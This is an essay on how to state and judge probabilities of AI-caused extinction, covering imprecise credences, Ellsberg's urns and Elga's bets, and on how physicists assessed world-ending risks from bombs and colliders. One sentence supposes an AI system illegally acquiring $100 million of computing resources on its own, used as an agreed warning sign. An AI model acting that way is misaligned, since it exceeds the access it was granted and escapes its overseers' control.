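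Ann and Ben would both pay up to 10p today for a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens on the next trial. A bookmaker would have to offer a bet on more than one trial to tell them apart. A £1 ticket that wins only if the event happens on both of the next two trials is worth 1/10 × 2/11 of a pound to Ann, or 1.8p. It is worth 1.0p to Ben, because one occurrence would hardly change his estimate for the next trial.

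This example depends on repeatable trials, and extinction by AI has none. The years that people survive are too different to count as repeated trials, because the AI systems of 2030 will not be like those of 2026. There is therefore no long-run frequency of extinction for Ann's 34% to describe.

A range can still be meaningful for a one-off event. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence is equally likely to be easy or hard to control, and puts the risk of doom at 1% if it is easy and 19% if it is hard. Their p(doom) is 10%, and it would move to 1% or 19% if they found out which was true. The range depends on what they imagine finding out, since learning everything about the future would move anyone's credence to 0% or 100%. An error bar on a credence is therefore unclear unless the person also states what information could move it that far.

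Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends giving an exact best guess and saying how easily it might change. Someone whose best guess is 0.37 might add that an hour's thought could double or halve it. Rounding to "roughly 0.4" would throw away information. Someone who expects their credence either to double or to halve must think halving twice as likely, because a present credence has to equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by their probability.

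Other people can check the range someone gives for p(doom) long before they can check the p(doom) itself, by asking the person again later. Dan Hendrycks's p(doom) rose from about 20% to above 80% in two years, which suggests that the first figure should have had a wide range.

### Knight's uncertainty and Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight argued that some probabilities can't be measured. He used "risk" for cases in which people know how often each outcome occurs in a group of similar situations, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with fire insurance. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to any such group. His example was a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer bases his decision on both an estimate of how the expansion will turn out and a separate judgement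 of how likely that estimate is to be right.

John Maynard Keynes took a similar view in the same year, denying that anyone could give a numerical value to every probability (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*).

Extinction by AI is plainly a case of uncertainty in Knight's sense, but his book gives people who refuse to put a number on it less support than they might expect. Knight wrote that for a single case, "there is no difference for conduct" between risk and uncertainty. A person expresses their opinion as a probability and treats it like any other. Knight qualified this because intelligent people rarely regard one decision as completely isolated from the rest of their lives. The only exception he allowed was a decision that put a person's whole fortune or life at stake, and extinction clearly fits that exception.

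Daniel Ellsberg argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that the difference can matter even for a single choice. He described two urns of 100 balls, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Most of the people he asked preferred the known urn, whether they were betting on red or on black.

No single credence is consistent with preferring the known urn for both a bet on red and a bet on black. Someone who prefers it for the bet on red must have a credence below 50% that a ball from the unknown urn is red. If they also prefer it for the bet on black, their credence in black must be below 50%, so their credence in red must be above 50%.

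Ellsberg found the same pattern with one urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. People usually prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue. When yellow also wins in both bets, most prefer "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow". Yet yellow adds the same chance of winning to each bet, so it should not change which is better. Ellsberg tried these choices on leading theorists, including Leonard Savage, who broke the conditions of his own theorem about preferences and stood by his choices when Ellsberg pointed this out.

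Ellsberg proposed a rule that fits these choices. A person averages a bet's value under their best estimate with its value under the worst estimate they consider reasonable, and gives the best estimate more weight the more they trust it. Suppose a winning bet pays £100. A bet on the known urn is worth £50 under either estimate. A bet on red from the unknown urn is worth £50 under the best estimate, that half the balls are red, and nothing under the worst, that none are, so with equal weights it is worth £25.

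People who choose like this may simply suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn of unknown contents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) cites two economists who give this explanation. The statistician Howard Raiffa objected more directly that anyone can toss a fair coin to decide whether to bet on red or black from the unknown urn, which gives them exactly a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. This seems to me a good reason to stop avoiding that urn, but it doesn't help with AI, because nobody can toss a coin to decide whether they will benefit from extinction or from survival.

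### Belief as a set of probabilities

The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley went further than Ellsberg, arguing that when evidence is thin or unspecific, a rational person should not have a single credence. Adam Elga, a Princeton philosopher who disagrees with them, gives an example in their favour in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010). A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It would be strange to insist that the chance of the next object being toothpaste is 54%, and even careful thought seems unlikely to produce a better number.

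Defenders of ranges represent a person's state of belief as a set of probability functions, each of which assigns a precise probability to every claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a definite opinion. If the person knows a coin is fair, every member assigns heads a probability of 50%. If the coin's bias is unknown, the members' probabilities may range from 0% to 100%. The set therefore distinguishes the two cases, which a single credence of 50% would not.

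Ranges can also come from precise numbers. In an earlier example, doom required four safeguards to fail, each with a 50% chance of failing, and treating the failures as independent gave a probability of 6.25%. If nobody knows how the failures are related, the probability that all four fail could be anything from 0%, if they never all fail together, to 50%, if one cause would defeat them all. Reporting that range avoids assuming that the failures are independent.

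When new evidence arrives, each member of the committee applies Bayes' theorem separately. Suppose a person's p(doom) runs from 1% to 50%, and they see evidence that is three times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. The lower end rises to 2.9% and the upper end to 75%, so the range is both higher and wider.

No evidence can change a range from 0% to 100%. The members at either end are certain that doom will or won't come, so evidence can't move them, and the members in between still cover every other value. A person who says "it could be anything" and means it literally has therefore adopted a view that no discovery can change. If the range is 1% to 99%, strong enough evidence would bring the members together, as it does Bayesians with different priors.

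Evidence can even turn a precise credence into the widest possible range, an effect that statisticians call dilation. The philosopher Roger White gives an example. A friend takes a claim about which you know nothing, such as "the village has a prime number of sheep", and writes either the claim or its denial, whichever is true, on the heads side of a fair coin. The friend writes the other on the tails side, hides which side is which, and tosses the coin. It lands with the claim showing. If x is a committee member's credence in the claim, that member's credence in heads becomes

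0.5x / (0.5x + 0.5(1 − x)) = x

The members all agreed on 50% before the toss. Since their values of x run from 0% to 100%, their credences in heads now do too, and the same would have happened if the denial had landed face up. Each member has reasoned correctly, but the result is strange. It means the width of a range is an unreliable measure of how little a person knows. Two reliable witnesses who contradict each other may also leave a person with a wide range, even though the person now has more evidence.

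The ends of a range also need justification. Someone who thinks the evidence is too weak to support 10% rather than 11% should find it equally hard to explain why their range stops at 50% rather than 51%. Some advocates accept this and let the ends be vague, which is more honest but makes the range harder to use.

### Choosing when the committee disagrees

A person with one credence can choose the action with the best average result, but a committee may disagree about which action that is. In an earlier example, a safety measure costs £1 billion and cuts the chance of a £10 trillion disaster by a tenth, so it is worth buying if the chance of disaster without it is above 0.1%. If a government's range runs from 1% to 50%, every member votes to buy the measure, so the width of the range doesn't matter. If the range runs from 0.01% to 20%, the members disagree.

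Theorists have suggested several rules for such cases. A permissive rule allows any action that at least one member thinks best, so the government could buy the measure or refuse it. Under the midpoint rule, the government acts as if the chance were 10% and buys it. Under maximin, the government judges each action by the worst average result any member expects from it, and chooses the action whose worst result is least bad. The most pessimistic member expects an average loss of £2 trillion without the measure and about £1.8 trillion with it, so the government buys it under this rule too. In this case, maximin amounts to letting the most pessimistic member decide, and many people would object to that.

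Elga argues that no rule of this sort is acceptable. He imagines a person who cares only about money and whose credence in some claim H runs from 10% to 80%. She knows that she will get two offers in quick succession and will learn nothing about H in between.

| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

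A person with a single credence x in H would value bet A at 15(1 − x) − 10x, or 15 − 25x dollars, and would accept it if x were below 60%. She would value bet B at 25x − 10 dollars and accept it if x were above 40%. Every number is below 60% or above 40%, so she would accept at least one of the bets. For the person with a range, bet A is worth anything from −$5 to $12.50 and bet B anything from −$7.50 to $10. The permissive rule allows her to refuse each bet, so she could refuse both and give up a guaranteed $5, which Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do.

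The midpoint rule avoids this, since she would bet as if her credence were 45% and accept both bets. But she would then also have to set a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. Elga objects that if her evidence is too vague for a credence of 45%, it is surely too vague for a price of $45. Another proposal is that refusing bet A narrows her range to between 60% and 80%, so she then accepts bet B. But if H is about tomorrow's rain, refusing a bet gives her no evidence about the weather.

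She might instead plan to accept bet B whenever she refuses bet A. Elga replies that once she is offered bet B, she stands to win or lose exactly the same amounts as someone who was never offered bet A. He sees no reason why only one of them may refuse bet B.

### Replies to Elga

Several critics pointed out that maximin gives the right answer in this example if she thinks ahead. Suppose she has accepted bet A. Adding bet B guarantees her $5, while keeping bet A alone gives her an expected loss of $5 under the most pessimistic member, so she would accept bet B. Suppose instead that she has refused bet A. Her expected loss on bet B is then $7.50 under the most pessimistic member, so she would refuse that too. When she receives the first offer, she can foresee this and knows she is choosing between both bets and neither, so she takes both.

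Elga accepted this in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), but noted that a person who follows maximin will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. Dilation helps to explain why. Before the coin in White's example lands, a £1 ticket on heads is worth 50p to every member of the committee. Once the person sees the upper side, the most pessimistic member values the ticket at nothing, so the person may prefer not to look.

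The reply also requires her to predict what she will do when she gets the second offer. Mahtani (2016) argues in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* that people with imprecise credences will bet in unstable ways, which would make this prediction impossible. If Mahtani is right, all the defences that depend on thinking ahead fail, whichever rule they use.

Bradley and Steele (2014) instead argue, in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, that Elga assumes too much about what rational choice requires, and that people can make reasonable sequences of decisions without a single credence. Levi had already accepted that a rational person could turn down both bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people who can't rank two very different goods, such as a career and a friendship, have similar trouble with sequences of choices, and nobody concludes that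 every good must have an exact value.

Elga's example does show that people with a wide range of probabilities still need to consider how their decisions fit together. A government that rejected one policy because the risk from AI might be low, and another because it might be high, could end up worse off than if it had adopted both. But even if Elga is right, his argument gives little support to published p(doom) figures. It concerns perfectly rational people, and he says two of them might have different precise credences on the same evidence. Evan Hubinger would then have a reason to settle on one number, but other people would have no reason to adopt it.

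### Probabilities that depend on how someone sees the world

The 2026 LessWrong essay that contrasts asteroid impacts with AI doom gives a different argument against single figures. It takes a Bayesian view and generally supports putting numbers on uncertainty, but argues that p(doom) is "non-canonical", meaning that reasonable people with different accounts of how the world works will get different probabilities from the same evidence, and that more evidence of the usual kind won't make their estimates converge.

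Suppose there are two families of theories about AI. In the dangerous family, the chance of doom is 80%, and in the mild family it is 2%. One person gives the dangerous family a weight of 90% and the other gives it 10%:

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 2% = 72.2%

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 2% = 9.8%

Suppose both families predict the record so far equally well, with AI becoming more capable every year and no catastrophe yet. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so both people keep the weights they started with. Another such year will leave them at 72.2% and 9.8%. Other evidence may even push them further apart, as the discovery of a deceptive model did in an earlier example. Econometricians call a quantity "partially identified" when the data can narrow it to a range but not to a point within it. The essay applies this term to p(doom) and concludes that anyone who chooses a point within the range is reporting a worldview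 rather than a fact.

The commenter who thought an ideal reasoner could settle the question from existing evidence also pointed out that people do more than state their priors when they argue. They defend claims about algorithms and economics, and their opponents attack those claims with other facts. The author replied that the amount of evidence doesn't matter if it fits both sides equally well, and that unlimited computing power can't create the evidence needed to decide between them.

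The author is right about the arithmetic, but the reply doesn't fully address the commenter's valid point. Part of the disagreement over AI may resemble disagreement about a digit of pi that nobody has calculated, in that people already have the facts that would settle it and differ because they haven't worked out what follows from them. Better arguments could then reduce this disagreement without new observations.

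The likelihood ratio is also unlikely to be exactly 1 for everything that has happened. The author concedes that rival views predict some parts of the record with different accuracy, but says that a successful theory can absorb the differences. However, a theory that fits every result only after adjustment assigned the actual result a lower probability beforehand than a theory that predicted it. Small differences also compound, so ten independent findings that each favour one view by a ratio of only 1.5 would multiply its odds by about 58.

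The essay's own remedy relies on this. It recommends that opponents agree on an event that would have to come before doom, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources on its own, and agree in advance on whether seeing it should raise or lower their estimates. If they can find such events, evidence can bring their estimates closer together. So the informal argument explains well why people still disagree, but it does not show that they always will.

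The essay's main illustration is weaker. It sets Eliezer Yudkowsky against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has compared building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. But as the author admits in a footnote, Bostrom doesn't defend a particular p(doom). He works out what people should do for values from 1% to 99%, so he and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about how to decide, not about how likely doom is.

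### The claims about computability

The essay's attempt to prove the conclusion with the mathematics of computation is much less convincing. It treats each view of the world as a programming language and gives a higher prior to theories with shorter programs. A theorem says that the lengths of a theory's shortest programs in two languages can differ by no more than the length of a program that translates between the languages. The essay assumes that translating between rival views of AI would take a very long program, so their priors could differ enormously. But the theorem sets only a maximum and doesn't show that the actual difference is large. Nobody has measured the length of such a program for two people who can discuss their views in English.

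A second argument concerns the meaning of doom, which some definitions extend to any permanent loss of humanity's potential. Confirming that a loss is permanent would require watching forever. The essay argues that no computer program could correctly sort every possible future into "doom" and "not doom", and concludes that a precise percentage is an illusion.

This doesn't follow, because people can calculate probabilities for events that no one could ever confirm. For example, a gambler might start with £1, bet £1 at a time with a 60% chance of winning each bet, and stop only if the money runs out. The chance that it never runs out is 1 − 0.4/0.6, or exactly one third, although no finite number of bets could prove that it never will. The difficulty also disappears for a claim with a deadline, such as Hubinger's, because by the end of the decade AI either will have killed everyone or won't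 have.

Even without the computability claims, there is still a case for reporting the whole range of estimates that reasonable views of the world produce, which in the example is 9.8% to 72.2%. But someone has to decide which views are reasonable. A range that included both Yann LeCun's and Roman Yampolskiy's estimates would run from almost 0% to almost 100%, and a reader would learn almost nothing from it.

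### Taking the risk seriously without a position

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (October 2026), the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Timothy Gowers discusses the danger without arguing for any particular view of its size. He says that climate change had always worried him more, and that he had avoided thinking about extinction by AI because he feared what it would commit him to. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of everyone dying within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that risk.

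Gowers changed course after Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won the Fields Medal himself, gave up mathematical research to work on AI safety and founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers joined its scientific advisory panel because he didn't know how worried to be, not because he shared Tsimerman's level of concern. He describes himself as "far too uncertain" to persuade anyone that a particular position is right. He wants readers to stop relying on the first objections that occur to them, since people who have studied the subject answered those long ago.

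Gowers does use a probability to explain why the work is worth doing. If mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is about a thousandth of the world's population, so he must mean a tenth of a percentage point. The answer is the same whether the risk falls from 10% to 9.9% or from 50% to 49.9%, so Gowers doesn't have to choose between them, but he does have to assume that the risk starts at 0.1% or more. If it were 0.01%, eliminating it would save about 800,000 lives on average.

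## How physicists have judged the risk that an experiment destroys the world

At least twice, someone has suggested that a physics experiment might destroy all life on Earth. Physicists had no earlier disasters to count, so they relied mainly on theory and on evidence from nature, and they rarely stated a probability.

### Setting fire to the atmosphere

In 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the bomb's heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division of the bomb project, described what followed in a 1991 interview that Horgan printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer took the "terrible possibility" to his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe did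 some calculations and found it "just incredibly unlikely".

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a 1946 report for Los Alamos National Laboratory. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. The main loss comes from electrons, which give off radiation as they pass nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes. The three physicists compared the gain and the loss at a range of temperatures.

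When the physicists didn't know a quantity, they chose a value that made ignition more likely. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, for example, so in one calculation they assumed a reaction every time two nuclei touched. Energy losses still exceeded energy gains at every temperature, although at around 100 billion degrees the losses were less than three times the gains. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken more than a thousand tonnes of bomb fuel, burned completely. The first atomic bomb, which the project tested in July 1945, contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

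The report gave no probability. It concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but it couldn't exclude a more complicated kind of burning, and it called further work "highly desirable". In 1979 two physicists at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, did a more thorough calculation. They found that an explosion could spread through the oceans only if seawater had about twenty times as much deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) as it does and a bomb of 20 million megatons set off the explosion.

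The famous figure of three in a million comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly* by the novelist Pearl Buck. She reported that Compton had decided to go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was below that, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Max Tegmark's "Compton constant" for AI takes its name from this story.

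Compton may never have calculated such a figure. In Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Philip Ball, who criticised Hubinger's estimate, points out that many of the Compton quotations in Buck's article repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place. Bethe said that Buck had misunderstood Compton completely. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) argues that Compton probably did give Buck the figure, since he never corrected her. But Kent found nothing in the Los Alamos report that could have been used to derive a probability. When he asked Bethe about it through a colleague in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head".

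Bethe held that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He had been less dismissive in public just after the war, when he called concern about a chain reaction in air or water "very well taken" and in need of detailed examination (Bethe, 1946). His later certainty rested on well-tested physics, but it also depended on an argument that people had worked out and could have got wrong.

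### Strangelets at Brookhaven

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. A reader of *Scientific American* asked whether it might create a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it might instead make strangelets, which he called a "speculative but quite respectable possibility". He said a disaster was "not plausible", but *The Sunday Times* soon ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth", according to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008).

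A strangelet is a hypothetical particle that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei, which are positive, and might convert them into strange matter. It could keep growing until it consumed the Earth. A positive strangelet would repel nuclei and be harmless.

Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, to review the danger. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* listed four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to matter, the most stable kind would have to be negatively charged, and RHIC would have to be able to make it. They had theoretical reasons to doubt each condition. But physicists could not calculate the properties of strange matter precisely, so the reviewers also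 looked for evidence that didn't depend on such calculations.

The evidence came from cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. Some are heavy nuclei, and the Moon has no atmosphere to stop them, so they have been hitting its surface for billions of years. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that energetic iron nuclei strike iron on the Moon's surface about 60 billion times a second, or about 10²⁸ times over the Moon's lifetime. None of these collisions has turned the Moon into strange matter. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years.

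If the Moon's collisions were equivalent to RHIC's, the rule for events that have never happened (an upper limit of 3/n on the probability after n trials) would give a limit of 3 × 10⁻²⁸ per collision, or 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ for RHIC's whole run. But most of the Moon's collisions involve lighter nuclei or lower energies, and counting only the most similar ones makes the limit much weaker.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, identified another problem, which is that the Moon could have survived even if RHIC was dangerous. A strangelet made when a cosmic ray hit a stationary nucleus on the Moon would fly onwards at nearly the speed of light and probably break up when it hit something. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so they could leave a strangelet almost at rest, with a better chance of surviving.

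Dar and colleagues turned to the rare occasions when two cosmic rays collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift in the gas between the stars, and some would end up inside new stars and destroy them in explosions that look like supernovae. If p is the chance that one RHIC-like collision makes a dangerous strangelet, they calculated that the average star would contain about 10¹⁶ × p of them. A galaxy like ours has about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars, and the strangelets would have built up over about 10¹⁰ years, so the number of stars destroyed each year would be:

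2.5 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁶ × p / 10¹⁰ = 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p

Astronomers see at most about five supernovae per thousand years in such a galaxy, and would have noticed if strangelets were adding another 2.5, so p is below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. With 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the chance of RHIC making a dangerous strangelet is below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year.

Both groups published several limits, which depend on how pessimistic the assumptions are. Kent multiplied such limits by the world's population, then about six billion, to find how many deaths each allowed on average.

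| Evidence and assumptions | Upper limit for ten years of RHIC | Average deaths at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dar and colleagues: supernovae, main result | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Dar and colleagues: slow destruction of the Earth | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Jaffe and colleagues: the Moon, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Jaffe and colleagues: the Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

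Dar and colleagues said their main result meant that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Kent showed that this was a mistake. If the true risk were at their limit of 1 in 500 million per year, the chance of disaster over 500 million years would be about 63%. Jaffe and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised such remarks, they withdrew them and made clear that they relied on theory. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) also described how strangelets with unfortunate properties could evade all the limits.

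Kent stressed that these figures are upper limits, not estimates. If current theory is right, the true risk is zero. He objected that physicists had offered the limits alone as sufficient reassurance. He doubted that the government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. British rules for nuclear waste capped the risk of accidents that might kill around five people at about one in a million per year. Kent applied the same standard to the world's population and got a maximum of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, which fell to 10⁻²² when he counted future generations. Alvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population.

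Kent's multiplication is a fair test of whether a limit is reassuring by itself, but it isn't a forecast of deaths, and a weak limit doesn't show that an experiment is dangerous. For example, when Dar and colleagues applied their method to a planned heavy-ion experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the safety margin shrank by a factor of about 50,000 because collisions at that energy are rarer in space. This implies a limit of roughly 1 in 10,000 per year.

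Brookhaven's reviewers also considered whether a collision could tip empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had taken place in the part of the universe that could have affected us, so they put the risk from RHIC below 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that nobody exists in the places such a disaster has reached. Observers would therefore find their own world intact even if most worlds had been destroyed, so our survival does not by itself show that the risk is low.

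About five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom published a correction based on the Earth's age. They reasoned that if disasters were frequent, most civilisations would live on planets that formed much earlier than ours, so the Earth's late formation suggests that disasters are rare. They concluded that the risk from accelerators was below 10⁻¹² per year. Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that this was a "fundamental error". Most of these disasters can destroy a planet only after it has formed, so a planet that formed late is as likely as one that formed early to survive for a given time, and the date of formation is not evidence about the risk.

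### Black holes at CERN

As CERN prepared to start the LHC in 2008, some people feared it might make microscopic black holes. It could do so if extra dimensions of space made gravity much stronger than usual at very short distances, as in some theories. Stephen Hawking had calculated that black holes evaporate, and ones this small should vanish almost instantly, but nobody had observed this.

In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Giddings and Mangano asked what would happen if Hawking was wrong and microscopic black holes made at the LHC did not evaporate. Cosmic rays would make such black holes too, and any with an electric charge would slow down and stop inside the Earth or the Sun. Both have survived, so charged ones must be harmless. Neutral ones made by cosmic rays could pass straight through the Earth, whereas some made at the LHC might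 be slow enough to stay, so the Earth's survival does not show that neutral ones are harmless. But a new black hole would usually have a charge, and it would be strange if it could lose that charge but not evaporate, because both processes rely on the same quantum principles.

Giddings and Mangano assumed this anyway, and calculated how fast a stable, neutral black hole would grow. The rate depends on the distance at which gravity returns to its normal strength. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the natural lifetime of the solar system to do serious damage. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs, which are dead stars dense enough to stop even the fastest of these black holes, but astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so the Earth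 would be safe whatever the distance.

They concluded that there is "no risk of any significance whatsoever", but gave no probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), no physicist has published a probability for this danger, although Mangano mentioned one of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (2016), Sokolov and Pshirkov did a similar analysis for a proposed collider about seven times as powerful as the LHC.

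### The *Challenger* estimates

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from NASA's managers. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

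The shuttle's 24 successful missions before the loss of *Challenger* could hardly settle the disagreement, because a shuttle with a 1% chance of failure on each flight would complete 24 flights without loss about 79% of the time. Feynman looked at nearly 2,900 earlier flights by solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it should be.

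He estimated the risk from the shuttle's main engines partly from their record and partly by guessing. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three failures in the second half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so he put the risk from unknown faults at about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. The engine's manufacturer put the total risk at 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300, and managers at 1 in 100,000.

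The accident began in the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Hot gas had eroded the rings on earlier flights, in one case to a depth of a third of the ring's radius. Because a ring failed in tests only when a cut was three times as deep, officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not expect any cracks. NASA's mathematical model of the erosion was only a curve fitted to data, and the actual erosion was sometimes twice what the curve predicted.

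Feynman's own estimate was "of the order of a percent", though he said it was difficult to be more accurate. He wrote this after the accident, which made a high figure easier to believe. But the shuttle flew 135 missions in all, and NASA lost two, or about 1 in 68. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

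A safety calculation can give an extremely small risk, but the people who did it may have made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a way to take this into account. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) means the probability of the disaster given that the argument is sound, and it is all that a safety report can provide. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, disaster seems unlikely, and the reader gives that a one in a thousand chance too. The result is:

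P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw in the report. If the reported risk had been zero, as when Bethe called ignition of the atmosphere impossible, the total would still be about one in a million.

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often arguments fail. After adjusting for how closely different journals are scrutinised, one study estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would deserve retraction. Hospital staff get doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, despite having strong reasons to be careful. The supernova argument about RHIC has around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake. The retraction and dosing figures are frequencies of mistakes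 in other kinds of work, so someone has to judge how well they apply to physics.

A flaw can lie in the theory, the model or the calculation. The Castle Bravo nuclear test is an example of a flawed model. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos expected it to release between 4 and 8 megatons, but it released 15. Their model left out a reaction by which lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, added greatly to the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

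The Castle Bravo bomb came from the same laboratory as the report on igniting the atmosphere, and its designers knew that the stakes were high. They underestimated its yield by a factor of about two to four, roughly the smallest safety margin in the ignition report. The ignition argument was stronger than this comparison suggests, because it used deliberately pessimistic assumptions and no bomb could have reached the temperatures at which the margin became small. Still, Castle Bravo shows that excellent physicists can overlook an important reaction.

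The least certain term in the formula is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it is for the LHC. In the example above, raising it from one in a thousand to one in ten increases the total risk to about 1 in 10,000, while lowering it to one in a billion leaves the total at almost exactly the reported figure. A flawed safety argument can easily have a true conclusion, since there are many ways to make a mistake when analysing something harmless. Ord and colleagues thought the LHC needed further analysis before it started, but their case depends heavily on a subjective probability.

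They also considered whether the formula would make everyday acts seem too risky, because nobody can be completely sure that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answered that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. They accepted that their own argument may be wrong. If there is a 90% chance that it is, the risk in the example falls from one in a million to about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the reported figure.

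A second, independent argument reduces the problem, because the case for safety then fails only if both arguments do. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for this reason, since their white dwarf argument is needed only if black holes neither evaporate nor keep their charge. But it is hard to show that the arguments are independent, because they all rely on some of the same physics.

### What the cases have in common with AI

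*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the warnings about *Challenger* with those about AI. It answers the objection that the shuttle engineers had objective probabilities by arguing that they had no large statistical trials either, so the difference is "one of degree". This answer is correct but incomplete. Feynman had to guess how many surprises remained in the engines, and anyone who accepted the safety case for RHIC or the LHC had to judge whether its authors had missed something. People who estimate the risk from AI make the same sort of judgement.

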